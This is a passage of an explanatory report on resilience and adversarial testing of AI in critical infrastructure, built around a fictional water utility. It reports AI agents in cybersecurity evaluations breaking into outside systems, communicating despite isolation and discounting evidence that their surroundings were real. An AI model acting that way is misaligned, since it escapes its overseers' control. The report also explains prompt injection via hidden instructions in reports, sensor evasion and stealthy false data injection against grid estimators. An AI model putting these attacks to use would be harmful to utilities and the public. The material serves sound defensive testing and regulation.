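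The usual remedy is to require confirmation from a second instrument. If the second instrument is as good as the first and its errors are independent, the pair catches 98 of the 100 faults, one fewer than the first instrument alone, and raises only about 100 false alarms in a million periods, so about half the alarms are real. But errors are rarely independent. If the second instrument repeats just one in ten of the first one's false alarms, the pair raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 11 is real. Two pressure sensors on the same pipe would probably do worse, because anything that disturbs one also affects the other.

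### A fallback for the burst detector

If the water utility's detector fails, the pumps should keep running under simpler control. Stopping them is safer during a burst, but at any other time it can contaminate the mains.

That simpler control could be a pressure switch in the pumping station, wired directly to the pump controller, that stops the pumps when pressure falls below a fixed limit. It shares no sensors, radio link or software with the detector. But it reacts later than the detector and misses small bursts, so the utility would send staff to inspect the oldest mains more often while the detector was out of use.

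The utility should also limit what the detector can do while it is working. The detector can send the controller a request to act, but the controller responds only if the station's flow meter also shows unusually high flow, as a burst would cause. It then slows the pumps to a preset speed that keeps groundwater out, and a shift worker decides whether to stop them completely. The town can tolerate this slowdown when the detector is wrong. A fire crew drawing water also lowers the pressure and raises the flow, so the flow meter cannot distinguish this from a burst. The fire service would have to call the control room so that the shift worker could turn a key that restricts the detector to warnings.

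The thresholds for taking control away from the detector might look like this, although a real utility would derive the numbers from its own records:

| Problem | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The detector crashes | No "alive" signal for three minutes | The controller ignores the detector, and the pressure switch remains as protection |
| A sensor freezes | Exactly the same reading for ten minutes | The controller ignores the detector until staff have checked the sensor |
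| False alarms multiply | More than three unconfirmed bursts in a day | The detector may only give warnings |
| The detector misses a burst | The pressure switch trips, or a resident reports a flooded street | Staff switch the detector off until the vendor has explained the miss |
| The detector drifts | The weekly average score leaves its normal range | The detector may only give warnings until it passes a new test |

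In each case, only a named person should be able to return control to the detector. If control returned automatically, a loose cable could keep switching it back and forth.

The utility could begin the rehearsals on a spare controller, replaying old pressure records while engineers crash the detector, freeze it or flood it with false bursts. CISA recommends starting with test equipment and moving to the live plant only after enough testing elsewhere. The engineers should include a detector frozen on "normal", because it still looks healthy on the screen, whereas a crashed detector disappears.

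Next, the shift staff would run the real plant without the detector for a few hours on a quiet night, with advance notice. Later drills would be unannounced, and one should last more than two days so that it spans several shift changes and a weekend. The utility should also run a drill without its most experienced engineer and without calling the vendor. Each time, it would record how long staff took to notice the failure and take over, how low the pressure fell, and where the written procedure was wrong. Staff should then practise handing control back, since a detector that has missed two days of readings may start with a burst of false alarms.

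### Can people take over?

Many industrial security staff do not know whether their plants could run by hand for long. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, surveyed 696 industrial security practitioners in 2026. It asked whether their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand, without the central control system, for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially capable, and 40% did not know.

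These are opinions, so some of the 15% may be wrong and some of the 40% may cope well. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that the survey had seven vendor sponsors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. They benefit from worrying results, though this result supports drills more than monitoring tools. SANS asked about losing the whole control system, whereas a utility that loses only its burst detector still has its screens and pump controllers, so its staff have a much easier task.

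Senior security executives, whom SANS surveyed separately, were far more confident than the practitioners. All who answered expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised their office IT. Zorz reports that 38% thought it could continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% for a time on manual controls. The contrast with the practitioners is weaker than it looks, because the executives answered a different question and SANS did not disclose how many took part. Still, only 14% of the executives reported routine technical testing, and just 58% of the drills required the participation of plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to run the plant by hand.

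In its 2023 survey, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. That figure could include plans that work only for an afternoon, but running this way for 48 hours requires relief crews, spare parts and people who can work through several nights. In 2026, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

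Testing recovery plans regularly seems to help, although the evidence is weak. Hinton reports that 46% of organisations that tested their plans every year and included control systems in their recovery planning expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Organisations that test regularly may simply have more money and staff. Their estimates may also be too optimistic, since the data recovery company Cohesity found that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

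AI could make manual operation harder by taking away the everyday practice that keeps staff competent. CISA lists this skill erosion as a risk but cites no study of it in industrial plants. Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can become cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and searching for growths is quite different from running pumps. Control room staff could plausibly lose more skill, though, because they would operate manually only during rare failures, while these doctors still did some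 examinations without AI.

### Running the plant in isolation

Governments now want operators to be able to run for much longer than 48 hours without outside connections. The CI Fortify campaign began in Australia, where the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) set the goal of isolating vital OT for three months while maintaining critical services. CISA started its own version in 2026. According to the trade site Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants operators to plan for safe isolated operation "for weeks to months" and to practice switching to manual control in case isolation fails.

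An isolated plant loses its links to the office, the vendors and the internet but keeps its own control system, so isolation is not the same as manual operation. The SANS figure therefore does not mean that 85% of plants would miss the three-month target. Some work does become manual, for instance when an engineer has to phone a neighbouring utility because the two control systems can no longer exchange data.

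The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide written with CISA and agencies in Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes how operators can prepare to isolate critical systems. It came out in the same week as the attacks on Minnesota's water utilities, as Plumb (2026) noted in *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*. Operators first identify the systems their service cannot run without and the customers who depend on it most, such as hospitals. They then map every connection to those systems, build points where they can cut the connections, and write and test a plan for cutting them. The plan should increase isolation in stages, with triggers agreed in advance for each stage. In the guide's example, a power company first blocks remote workers, later cuts the links between office and plant, and finally isolates the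 plant completely.

At the water utility, each stage would affect the AI differently. Blocking remote access could stop the detector's vendor from repairing it. Cutting the link between office and plant would stop new alarm logs from reaching the language model, which might keep answering questions from old ones unless someone switched it off. The detector could keep working in complete isolation, but only if it never has to contact the vendor's licence server and its sensors do not report over a phone company's network. Such dependencies are hard to find by reviewing documents, and testing one system at a time may miss some, so the Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together.

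The guide also tells operators to keep a printed copy of the plan. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, repeats this advice in *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*. The printed copy matters more if staff usually ask a chatbot for procedures, since the chatbot may be among the first things they lose.

### Dependence on a few AI providers

A single utility can plan for the loss of its AI provider, but it is harder to plan for hundreds of utilities losing the same provider on the same day. Pendleton and colleagues warn in their Carnegie paper that investment in AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, much as cloud computing already is, and they cite several large cloud outages as evidence of the danger. The grid also increasingly depends on AI, which runs in data centres that need water for cooling and electricity from the grid. A long power cut could therefore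 disable some of the tools that engineers would use to end it.

Suppose 100 utilities each use a different AI provider, and each provider fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. On an average day one utility is without its AI, and ten would almost never lose it at once. If all 100 share one provider with the same failure rate, each utility loses its AI just as often, but they all lose it together on three or four days a year. On those days, neighbouring utilities can't lend each other staff, and they all call the same support line. The shared provider may well be more reliable than the small ones, but it would have to be much more reliable to make up for failing everywhere at once.

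Many operators are already in a similar position with conventional suppliers. SANS asked what would happen if an organisation's main automation vendor vanished overnight. Hinton reports that only 10% of respondents could operate indefinitely, while 58% would shut down or be unable to operate within a year. Replacing the vendor would take one to three years for 42% of respondents. AI built into the vendor's equipment, as the burst detector was, makes the operator depend on another company and gives it no new way to end that dependence.

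Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments and businesses apply established methods for managing the risks of new technology to AI in infrastructure. They want this done now because removing AI or fixing its problems later could be prohibitively expensive. They also expect AI to gradually replace human workers, which would leave fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse course. They think the current investment boom can cover the cost of making systems more resilient. This is plausible for large technology companies, but small water utilities have seen little of that money.

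The most useful step for operators may be to test whether critical operations can continue when an outside provider fails. The law firm Crowell, in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, recommends such stress tests for cloud and other outside dependencies. CISA suggests that operators ask vendors whether their AI can run on the operator's premises without a constant internet connection, and that contracts state when the operator may disable it.

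There is also a good argument that AI can make services more resilient. Pendleton and colleagues themselves list safer transport and faster discovery of weaknesses in OT among its benefits. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry group's report of November 2026, concludes that attackers with AI now move faster than traditional defences. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, and its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration include measures to bring AI-enabled defences into OT, improve basic security and increase resilience during disruptions. Some of the coalition's members sell OT security products and would gain from some of these measures. But the SANS survey gives the argument some support, since organisations discovered only 41% of their incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years.

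Whether AI makes a service more or less resilient depends largely on what the operator gives up when installing it. If the water utility keeps its pressure switch, its paper procedures and enough trained staff on the night shift, it loses some early warning of bursts during a vendor outage. The same outage leaves nobody to inspect the pipes if the utility has cut the night shift because the detector monitored the mains.

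## What do the standards mean by adversarial testing, and who has to do it?

A fallback limits the damage when an AI system fails, but the operator still has to find out how an attacker could cause the failure. The usual way is adversarial testing, which means trying to make the system fail as an attacker would. Laws, standards and sales brochures use this term, and the related term "red teaming", for at least four activities, so an operator that asks a supplier for one may well get another.

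| Test | What the testers attack | Who usually does it | What the operator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The computers, networks and accounts around the AI | Security specialists, within an agreed scope | A ranked list of weaknesses |
| Robustness measurement | The model alone, through altered inputs | The model's developer or a laboratory | An error rate for each size of alteration |
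| AI red teaming | The AI system, through anything it reads | People or programs that try to provoke harmful behaviour | Examples of attacks that worked, often with a success rate |
| Threat-led penetration test | A whole organisation at work, including its staff | A team that imitates particular real attackers | An account of how far the team got and what the defenders noticed |

### The four tests at a water utility

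Suppose the water utility hires a penetration tester, who guesses the password of the detector vendor's maintenance account and uses it to reach the historian. That weakness puts the AI at risk because anyone who can write to the historian can poison the detector's training data. But the tester never ran the detector, and a stronger password would not stop the model from misreading slightly altered inputs.

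A robustness measurement looks for exactly that weakness. Engineers take a set of recorded inputs with known answers and calculate the model's robust accuracy *R* for a given limit *ε* on the alteration:

*R*(*ε*) = (inputs *x* for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) is correct for every *δ* no larger than *ε*) / (all inputs tested)

At *ε* = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it can only stay the same or fall as *ε* grows. Nobody can try every *δ*, so engineers usually run a program that searches for a harmful one. The program may miss some, which makes the model look better than it is. For small models, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that no *δ* within the limit changes the answer, which is more realistic for a pressure detector than for a large language model.

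Suppose the utility replays 200 recorded bursts. The detector catches 196 of them unaltered, 192 with random sensor noise of up to 0.05 bar, and only 130 when a program picks the most harmful shift of the same size that it can find. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which concerns unintentional changes in the data, such as those caused by a new housing estate. A vendor that advertises a detector as "robust to 0.05 bar" could be referring to the test with random noise or the one with deliberately harmful shifts.

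Only some of the international standards for these measurements have been published. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists a published ISO/IEC series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The series on testing AI in general and the series on AI in functional safety were still in development in July 2026.

AI red teaming has no fixed set of alterations. The utility's testers could hide instructions in contractors' reports that the language model reads, pretend to be the chief engineer, or ask about a chlorine alarm in the hurried shorthand of a night shift. They succeed if the model recommends something dangerous. The result depends heavily on the testers' imagination and on how long they keep trying.

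In conventional security, a red team attacks an organisation. A supplier that says it has "red-teamed" its product may mean that it tried to break into its own offices, or that it spent an afternoon entering difficult prompts into a chatbot.

Threat-led penetration testing is the most demanding form of organisational adversarial testing. The *DORA* page of the FMA, Austria's financial regulator, describes it as imitating the tactics and techniques of real attackers against a firm's critical live systems. The testers first study who would plausibly attack the firm and how. Most of the defenders do not know that a test is under way, so the firm also learns whether they notice. The testers have no reason to target an AI model unless a real attacker would go through it, and using a stolen password is often easier than that.

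### What the AI Act requires

EU law does not explicitly require the water utility to attack its own detector. The closest duty will fall on the detector's vendor once the postponed rules apply, if the detector is high-risk.

Article 15(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The list does not name prompt injection, but "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" probably covers it. It is less clear whether the requirement covers insiders. An engineer with legitimate access to the training data could poison it more easily than anyone else, but is not obviously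 an unauthorised third party.

The paragraph contains no test, pass mark or interval. Article 15(2) only has the Commission encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements, including Article 15. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. The vendor therefore has to test its detector, but it chooses the attacks, the strength of the assumed attacker and the passing threshold. It can also assess its own compliance, because Article 43 lets providers of the infrastructure systems in Annex III do so without an outside body.

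There is a case for this freedom, since a test for a pressure detector makes little sense for a language model. A fixed list of attacks would also soon be out of date, and vendors would train their models to withstand those attacks. But without a common test, two vendors can both report success and a utility cannot compare their results. The legislators could have left the choice of attacks open and still required every vendor to report, in a common format, what access the testers had and how long they tried.

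The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only in Article 55, which applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold only the largest models reach. The developer must test the model adversarially to find and reduce large-scale dangers, such as help with building weapons. The utility's cloud-based language model may be built on such a model. In that case, someone has already tested the underlying model adversarially, but probably not with false inspection reports about chlorine.

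Developers of these models have no harmonised standard to follow either. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. The Commission instead refers developers to a code of practice, which does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

### The unfinished European standard

For high-risk systems, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to provide the missing detail. Their draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, *prEN 18282* (2026), follows Article 15(5) closely. It sets out ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack in the article.

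A chapter on testing covers poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model, and red-team tests. It also covers which events in a system's life should trigger a test, the criteria for passing, and what testers should assume the attacker knows. That assumption could determine the result for the utility's detector, because testers who treat the model as secret will find fewer attacks than testers who first practise on the open-weight model it is built on, as a real attacker could.

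The draft leaves conventional IT security to other standards, so a vendor could follow all of it without commissioning a penetration test. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable while the techniques are immature, but it gives vendors an excuse to skip the hard tests. CEN and CENELEC acknowledge that their measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

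The draft is also late. The catalogue entry gives August 2025 as the due date for the enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote, but CEN and CENELEC did not open it until May 2026. The German standards body DIN (2026) took public comments until 15 July. The catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. They will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. They call this exceptional and temporary, and it probably saves some months. But if a water utility pointed out during the enquiry that a test was useless for pressure sensors, the first edition could still contain that test.

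The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission first reviews each published standard against the AI Act, and that providers get the presumption of compliance only once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. If the standard is published in January 2027, the Commission would have under 11 months to review and list it before the rules for infrastructure AI start. Vendors that wait for the listing may have very little time to run the tests.

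### Banks, grid companies and everyone else

Financial firms have the strictest testing duties. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires all but the smallest to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, using methods that range from vulnerability scans to penetration tests. Article 26 (European Union, 2022) also requires firms that the authorities select to undergo a threat-led test on live production systems at least every three years, though the authority can shorten or lengthen that interval.

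The European Commission's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025) sets the criteria for selecting firms and the rules for each phase of a test. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, according to the explainer site doratlpt.pages.dev. FMA notes that the most significant banks must always hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff, but need outside testers for every third test.

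A bank selected for testing has to include several or all of its critical functions in the test. A model that the bank uses to block fraudulent payments may well support one of those functions, but the testers can meet the requirement without trying to fool the model.

Grid companies in the US have to carry out vulnerability assessments, which are milder than adversarial testing. Assessors look for open ports, missing patches and similar weaknesses, but do not have to exploit them. *CIP-010-4 3.2*, myctrl.tools' reproduction of the NERC rule, requires an active assessment every 36 months, where technically feasible, for the control systems with the greatest impact on the grid. myctrl.tools also lists a requirement to assess new devices before they enter production, except for replacements that match an existing configuration.

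An assessor could find an open port on the server running a grid company's model without learning anything about the model. It is also unclear whether retraining the model would trigger a new assessment. NERC's configuration records cover items such as the operating system, installed software, ports and patches, and new weights for the same program do not clearly belong to any of these categories.

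NIS2 requires most other operators in the EU to have policies and procedures for judging whether their security measures work. A penetration test is an obvious way to do this, but the directive does not require one. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products, including pump controllers, to test the products' security regularly, but it does not specify that these tests must include attacks on an AI model.

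### How the voluntary texts compare

The UK's AI security code, which became ETSI's European standard, addresses operators more directly than the AI Act does. Under the code, developers "shall" test models and systems before release, and the organisations that deploy them "shall" test them again before use, with the developers' help. Both "should" use independent testers with relevant skills. The code is voluntary, so "shall" marks what a company must do to claim that it follows the code. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* calls the ETSI version the first globally applicable European standard on AI cybersecurity, so utilities outside Europe could also write it into their contracts.

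The joint guidance on AI in OT uses softer language. CISA and its partners list "Offensive Security Assessments/AI Red Teaming" with audit logs and dashboards among the regular checks for an example predictive maintenance system, which can only read plant data and make recommendations. If that system warrants red teaming, so does a detector that can stop pumps, so operators should probably treat the example as a minimum. The agencies also accept proof that the vendor carries out regular security audits, which is realistic for a utility with no AI specialists.

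CISA's guidance warns that international AI standards mostly assume an IT environment. This limits how far a plant can rely on a supplier's certificate. For example, a test designed for an office chatbot is unlikely to cover an answer that reaches a pump controller late.

NIST has not yet proposed any test for infrastructure AI in its planned profile. Sheh and Stanley give plant monitoring systems "hardened against adversarial input" as an example of what they want to encourage. They also want operators to watch for conditions outside a model's "verified regions of validity", the conditions in which somebody has checked that it works. Any operator can apply this idea now by recording the conditions in which it tested its model.

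### Why testers rarely attack a live plant

DORA requires tests on live systems, but the NERC rule, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CIP-010-4 3.2.1*, lets grid companies either use a test environment or assess the production environment in a way that minimises adverse effects. A water utility cannot take back dirty water that has reached a customer's tap, while a bank can usually reverse a mistaken payment.

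Old controllers can also fail under traffic that an office computer would ignore. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan et al., 2005), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, describes several such accidents. In one, a scan to identify the devices on a network made a robotic arm swing through 180 degrees. In another, testers hired to examine a gas utility's office network strayed into the control system and locked it up. The utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. Some controllers from that time are still in use.

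Attacks on a model are also hard to test on the live mains. The utility would need a real burst to test whether altered readings hide one, and it would have to risk contaminating the mains to test whether altered readings can cause a false stop.

Testing on a copy can miss problems because the copy never quite matches the plant. The real pumping station may have older firmware, or a modem that a contractor installed and forgot to document. NERC therefore requires grid companies that use a test environment to record how it differs from production. A red team can also work on the live office network and stop at the plant's boundary once it has shown that it could send a command to a pump.

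### A test programme for the water utility

The utility should start with a threat model, a list of who might attack, what they could reach and what they would want. CISA recommends using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue for conventional attacks. ATLAS helps the utility think of ways to attack the model, but it contains little about physical equipment such as pumps. The utility needs its own engineers to work out the physical consequences of an attack, and they can draw on a separate version of ATT&CK for industrial control systems.

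The utility might end up with four attacks:

- someone who controls the radio link from one sensor shifts its readings to hide a burst or invent one;
- an intruder in the historian relabels bursts as normal before the yearly retraining;
- a contractor's report carries hidden instructions for the language model;
- a thief uses the vendor's maintenance account to replace the detector's software.

A penetration test is the right tool for the stolen account, and would also show how easily an intruder could reach the historian. The vendor can then test the effect of poisoning by retraining a copy of the detector on deliberately mislabelled records. The other two attacks require a robustness measurement and AI red teaming.

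Before any testing starts, the utility should write down what counts as a pass. Once it has paid for a detector and announced it to the town council, its managers will be tempted to find almost any result acceptable. CISA gives an example of success metrics for an AI system that predicts generator failures: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. None of these concerns behaviour under attack, and the example's requirement that false alarms be "rare" has no number. The utility could do better with criteria like these, though the figures here are only illustrative:

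| Stage | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 500 simulated bursts with no attacker | The detector reports at least 490 within three minutes |
| Simulation | The same bursts, with the most harmful shift of up to 0.05 bar on any one sensor | It still reports at least 450 |
| Simulation | 300 reports with hidden instructions to play down alarms | The language model never advises ignoring or delaying an alarm |
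| Hardware rig | The detector floods the controller with false requests | The pump stays within its safe bounds in every run |
| Shadow running | Three months on live data, with no control over the pumps | No more than 15 false bursts |
| Limited control | One month at one station, with staff present | Pressure never falls below the safe minimum |

Simulation comes first because it is quick and harmless. Ten real bursts a year are too few to test on, but the utility can simulate hundreds in EPANET, a free US Environmental Protection Agency program that models water in pipe networks. CISA notes that crude simulations let engineers repeat tests faster in the early stages, and that virtual controllers help when physical effects don't matter.

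In the next stage, which engineers call hardware in the loop, a real controller runs a simulated pump. A computer calculates the pressure and sends the controller the same electrical signals that the sensors would. The controller responds as it would in the station, and the computer calculates how its commands would affect the water. Testers can attack as aggressively as they like because a failure would, at worst, break a spare controller. This stage also reveals delays that a pure simulation misses, such as a controller taking two seconds longer to respond when the network is busy.

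The next stage is shadow running, in which the detector reads live data and logs its results but isn't connected to the pump controller. At the false alarm rate assumed earlier, it should report about 13 false bursts in three months. Only two or three real bursts would occur in that time, so this stage mostly checks for false alarms. The utility then lets the detector slow the pumps at one station, preferably one whose customers can get water from elsewhere.

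The language model seems the most likely to fail, because it must give 300 safe answers out of 300 to pass. The utility should decide in advance what to do if the model fails. One option is to keep contractors' reports out of the material the model uses to answer questions about alarms, which would be less convenient but would remove that route for the attacker.

A pass applies only to the version the testers attacked, so the utility should repeat the relevant stages whenever the vendor retrains the detector or somebody replaces the sensors. The cloud company may update the language model without much notice, so the utility could keep a few dozen of the hidden instructions and rerun them every week.

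### When AI does the testing

AI agents can now do much of this work, and they may cost a small utility less than a team of specialists. They also add the risk that an agent looking for weaknesses will go beyond the scope of the test.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's models entered real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their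 surroundings were real.

Some of the most experienced AI developers failed to contain their own tests, so a water utility should not expect to contain its tests by relying on instructions to the agent. It can instead run the agent on a rig with no cable or radio link to the plant, the office or the internet. If the agent needs a model on a cloud server, the utility can allow that one connection and block everything else. Before the agent starts, an engineer should try to reach an outside website and a real pump controller from the agent's computer, and both attempts should fail. The rig should also contain no working passwords for the plant, in case someone plugs in the wrong cable during the test.

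## What have attacks on infrastructure AI shown, and how much does a passed test prove?

Researchers have tried many of the attacks that the fictional water utility would have to test for, though mostly on simulated plants and small test beds. The best-known early work targeted a statistical method that power grid companies used long before they adopted machine learning.

### False data in the power grid

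A grid's control centre cannot measure everything directly, and its meters are never perfectly accurate. It therefore runs a state estimator, a program that combines the readings to estimate the most likely state of the whole grid. A false reading usually conflicts with the others, which helps the estimator detect it. *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker can evade detection by choosing false readings that agree with one another.

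They used a simplified model of the grid in which the equations are linear:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *x* is the state of the grid, a list of unknowns such as voltage angles. The matrix *H* describes how each meter responds to the state, *e* is the meters' error, and *z* is the list of readings. The estimator finds the state *x̂* that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, which measures how far the readings are from what the meters should show in that state. A large residual sets off an alarm.

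Suppose an attacker adds a list of errors *a* to the readings. If *a* = *Hc* for some *c*, the false readings are exactly what the meters would show if the state had changed by *c*. The estimate moves by *c* and the residual stays the same:

‖(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*)‖ = ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖

In a small example, three equally accurate meters with *H* = (1, 2, 1) measure one unknown quantity, *x* = 10. Without meter error, the readings are (10, 20, 10) and the best estimate, *x̂* = (*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + *z*₃)/6, is 10. An attacker who changes the readings to (11, 22, 11) moves the estimate to 11 with a residual of zero, so no alarm threshold can catch the change. If the attacker changes only the first meter, the readings are (11, 20, 10), the estimate is about 10.2, and the residual is about 0.9.

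In an extended article under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) worked out how many meters an attacker needs. If a grid has *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, an attack always exists for someone who controls more than *m* − *n* meters. In the example, that means all three meters. Large grids can be easier to attack because each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby quantities, so the false readings can be confined to a small area. In a standard test grid with 300 buses (points where power lines meet) and 1,122 meters, controlling ten meters was usually enough to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount.

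The attacker also has to know *H*, which changes with maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in protected substations. Liu and colleagues add that the linear model is less accurate for large grids and that experienced staff may notice something odd. Even so, an AI system that relies on a state estimator for information about the grid will work from the same false data, and so will any safety check that uses the same estimate.

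### How physics limits an attacker

Evasion attacks use a similar trick against trained models, changing the input by some *δ* no larger than *ε*. An attacker can calculate the right change with a formula when the target is a linear estimator, but usually has to search for it when the target is a neural network.

Much of the research on evasion used photographs, in which an attacker can change every pixel independently. Readings from a plant depend on one another. When a main bursts, pressure falls at several sensors and more water flows out of the pumping station. An attacker who controls one sensor's radio link can make that sensor's readings look normal, but the neighbouring sensors and the flow meter will still show the burst.

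According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), false readings used to attack a grid's AI must obey the physics of the grid, pass the conventional residual check, fool the AI detector, and still have the physical effect the attacker wants. Methods copied directly from image research do poorly under these conditions. The report describes attacks that instead start with false data that already pass the residual check and adjust them until they also fool the detector.

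Operators can check sensor readings against physical rules that always hold, such as that a tank's level rises only if more water enters than leaves, but these checks miss many attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) tested them on labelled attacks on SWaT and WADI, two small water systems built for research. An attack counted as covered if more than 1% of its data broke a rule. Nine rules covered 20 of the 35 attacks on SWaT, and seven rules covered 3 of the 14 on WADI. One likely reason is that many attacks physically change the plant. If an intruder opens a valve, the tank drains and the sensors correctly report the falling level, so the readings break no rule.

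An attacker between the controller and the plant has even more freedom, because they can alter both the commands and the readings. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulated such an attack on the step that adds fluoride to drinking water. The attacker worked out how the process responds, then changed the target the process was following while hiding the change from the control room.

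Some models also take inputs from outside the plant, where the operator cannot guard them. Grid companies forecast electricity demand using weather data, which they often get from public sources. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes how an attacker could alter this data to distort the forecast that engineers use to restore power after a blackout. The engineers might then reconnect more customers than the damaged grid can supply, and the restoration could fail.

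### Attacks on grid models

Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows *H*. They simulated the 300-bus grid with a year of real hourly demand from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, and put sensors at 87 of the buses. Their attacker could read and change only the sensors it had compromised. It used those sensors' past readings to learn roughly how power and voltage move together, and trained a neural network to produce false readings that fit the pattern.

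The defenders had ten AI detectors, each set to raise false alarms on about 5% of normal hours. On average, the attack got past them 84% of the time. With only nine compromised sensors, it succeeded 82% of the time. The false data made the control centre misjudge where customers were using power, by an average of 22% of total demand, or about 4.1 gigawatts. The errors at different buses mostly cancelled out, leaving the total wrong by only about 30 megawatts on average, so a check on total demand would have revealed little.

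Checking data against the laws of electricity helped detectors a lot against cruder attacks. Random changes got past one detector about 90% of the time, but only 5% of the time when it also made this check. The new attack still got past the strongest detector of this kind 74% of the time, even though Islam and colleagues had trained the detectors on examples of the same attack. How much damage would follow is less clear, since they used a single simulated grid and did not simulate how the control room would respond to a false picture of it.

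An AI system's safety check can fail together with the system it is checking. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a local grid with 123 buses and 26 solar installations. The operator limits how much power the installations may export, because exporting too much raises the voltage above its safe range. An AI agent or another program submits a request to lift a limit, and a conventional grid simulation approves it if the predicted voltages are safe. The simulated attacker knew the operator's grid model and controlled the data that the solar equipment sent through its vendors' cloud services.

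The check approved 3% of the unsafe requests without an attack and 95% when given false solar data, even though it included the usual tests for bad data. Few other meters overlapped with the solar data, so the estimator had little to check that data against. Polling the same equipment again hardly helped, because the attacker could send the same false values twice. Widening the safety margin to 1% still let 22% of the unsafe requests through and blocked every safe one.

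Xia then added readings from four customers' electricity meters, which the attacker did not control. The new check added the voltage rise that the simulation predicted to each meter's reading and rejected the request if the sum was too high. Only 3.1% of the unsafe requests passed. The check also rejected 22% of the safe ones, although Xia had deliberately chosen requests close to the limit, which makes false rejections more likely.

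How an operator uses independent readings matters as much as having them. Xia also tried feeding the same four readings into the state estimator instead. With both methods adjusted to reject safe requests about equally often, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8%. The estimator had blended the true readings with the false ones. For the water utility, this result supports letting the station's flow meter block the detector's stop command directly, as in the earlier fallback design, rather than giving the detector the flow reading as one more input.

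### Attacks on language models

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested whether hidden instructions could corrupt industrial paperwork. They asked five language models to turn source documents into structured records, including maintenance work orders based on sensor logs and technicians' notes. The attacker needed only a way to add text to the source document or the prompt, and no knowledge of the model. The attacks succeeded in 65% of 3,000 trials. Hiding the text in the document, the method closest to the contractor's report at the water utility, worked 57% of the time.

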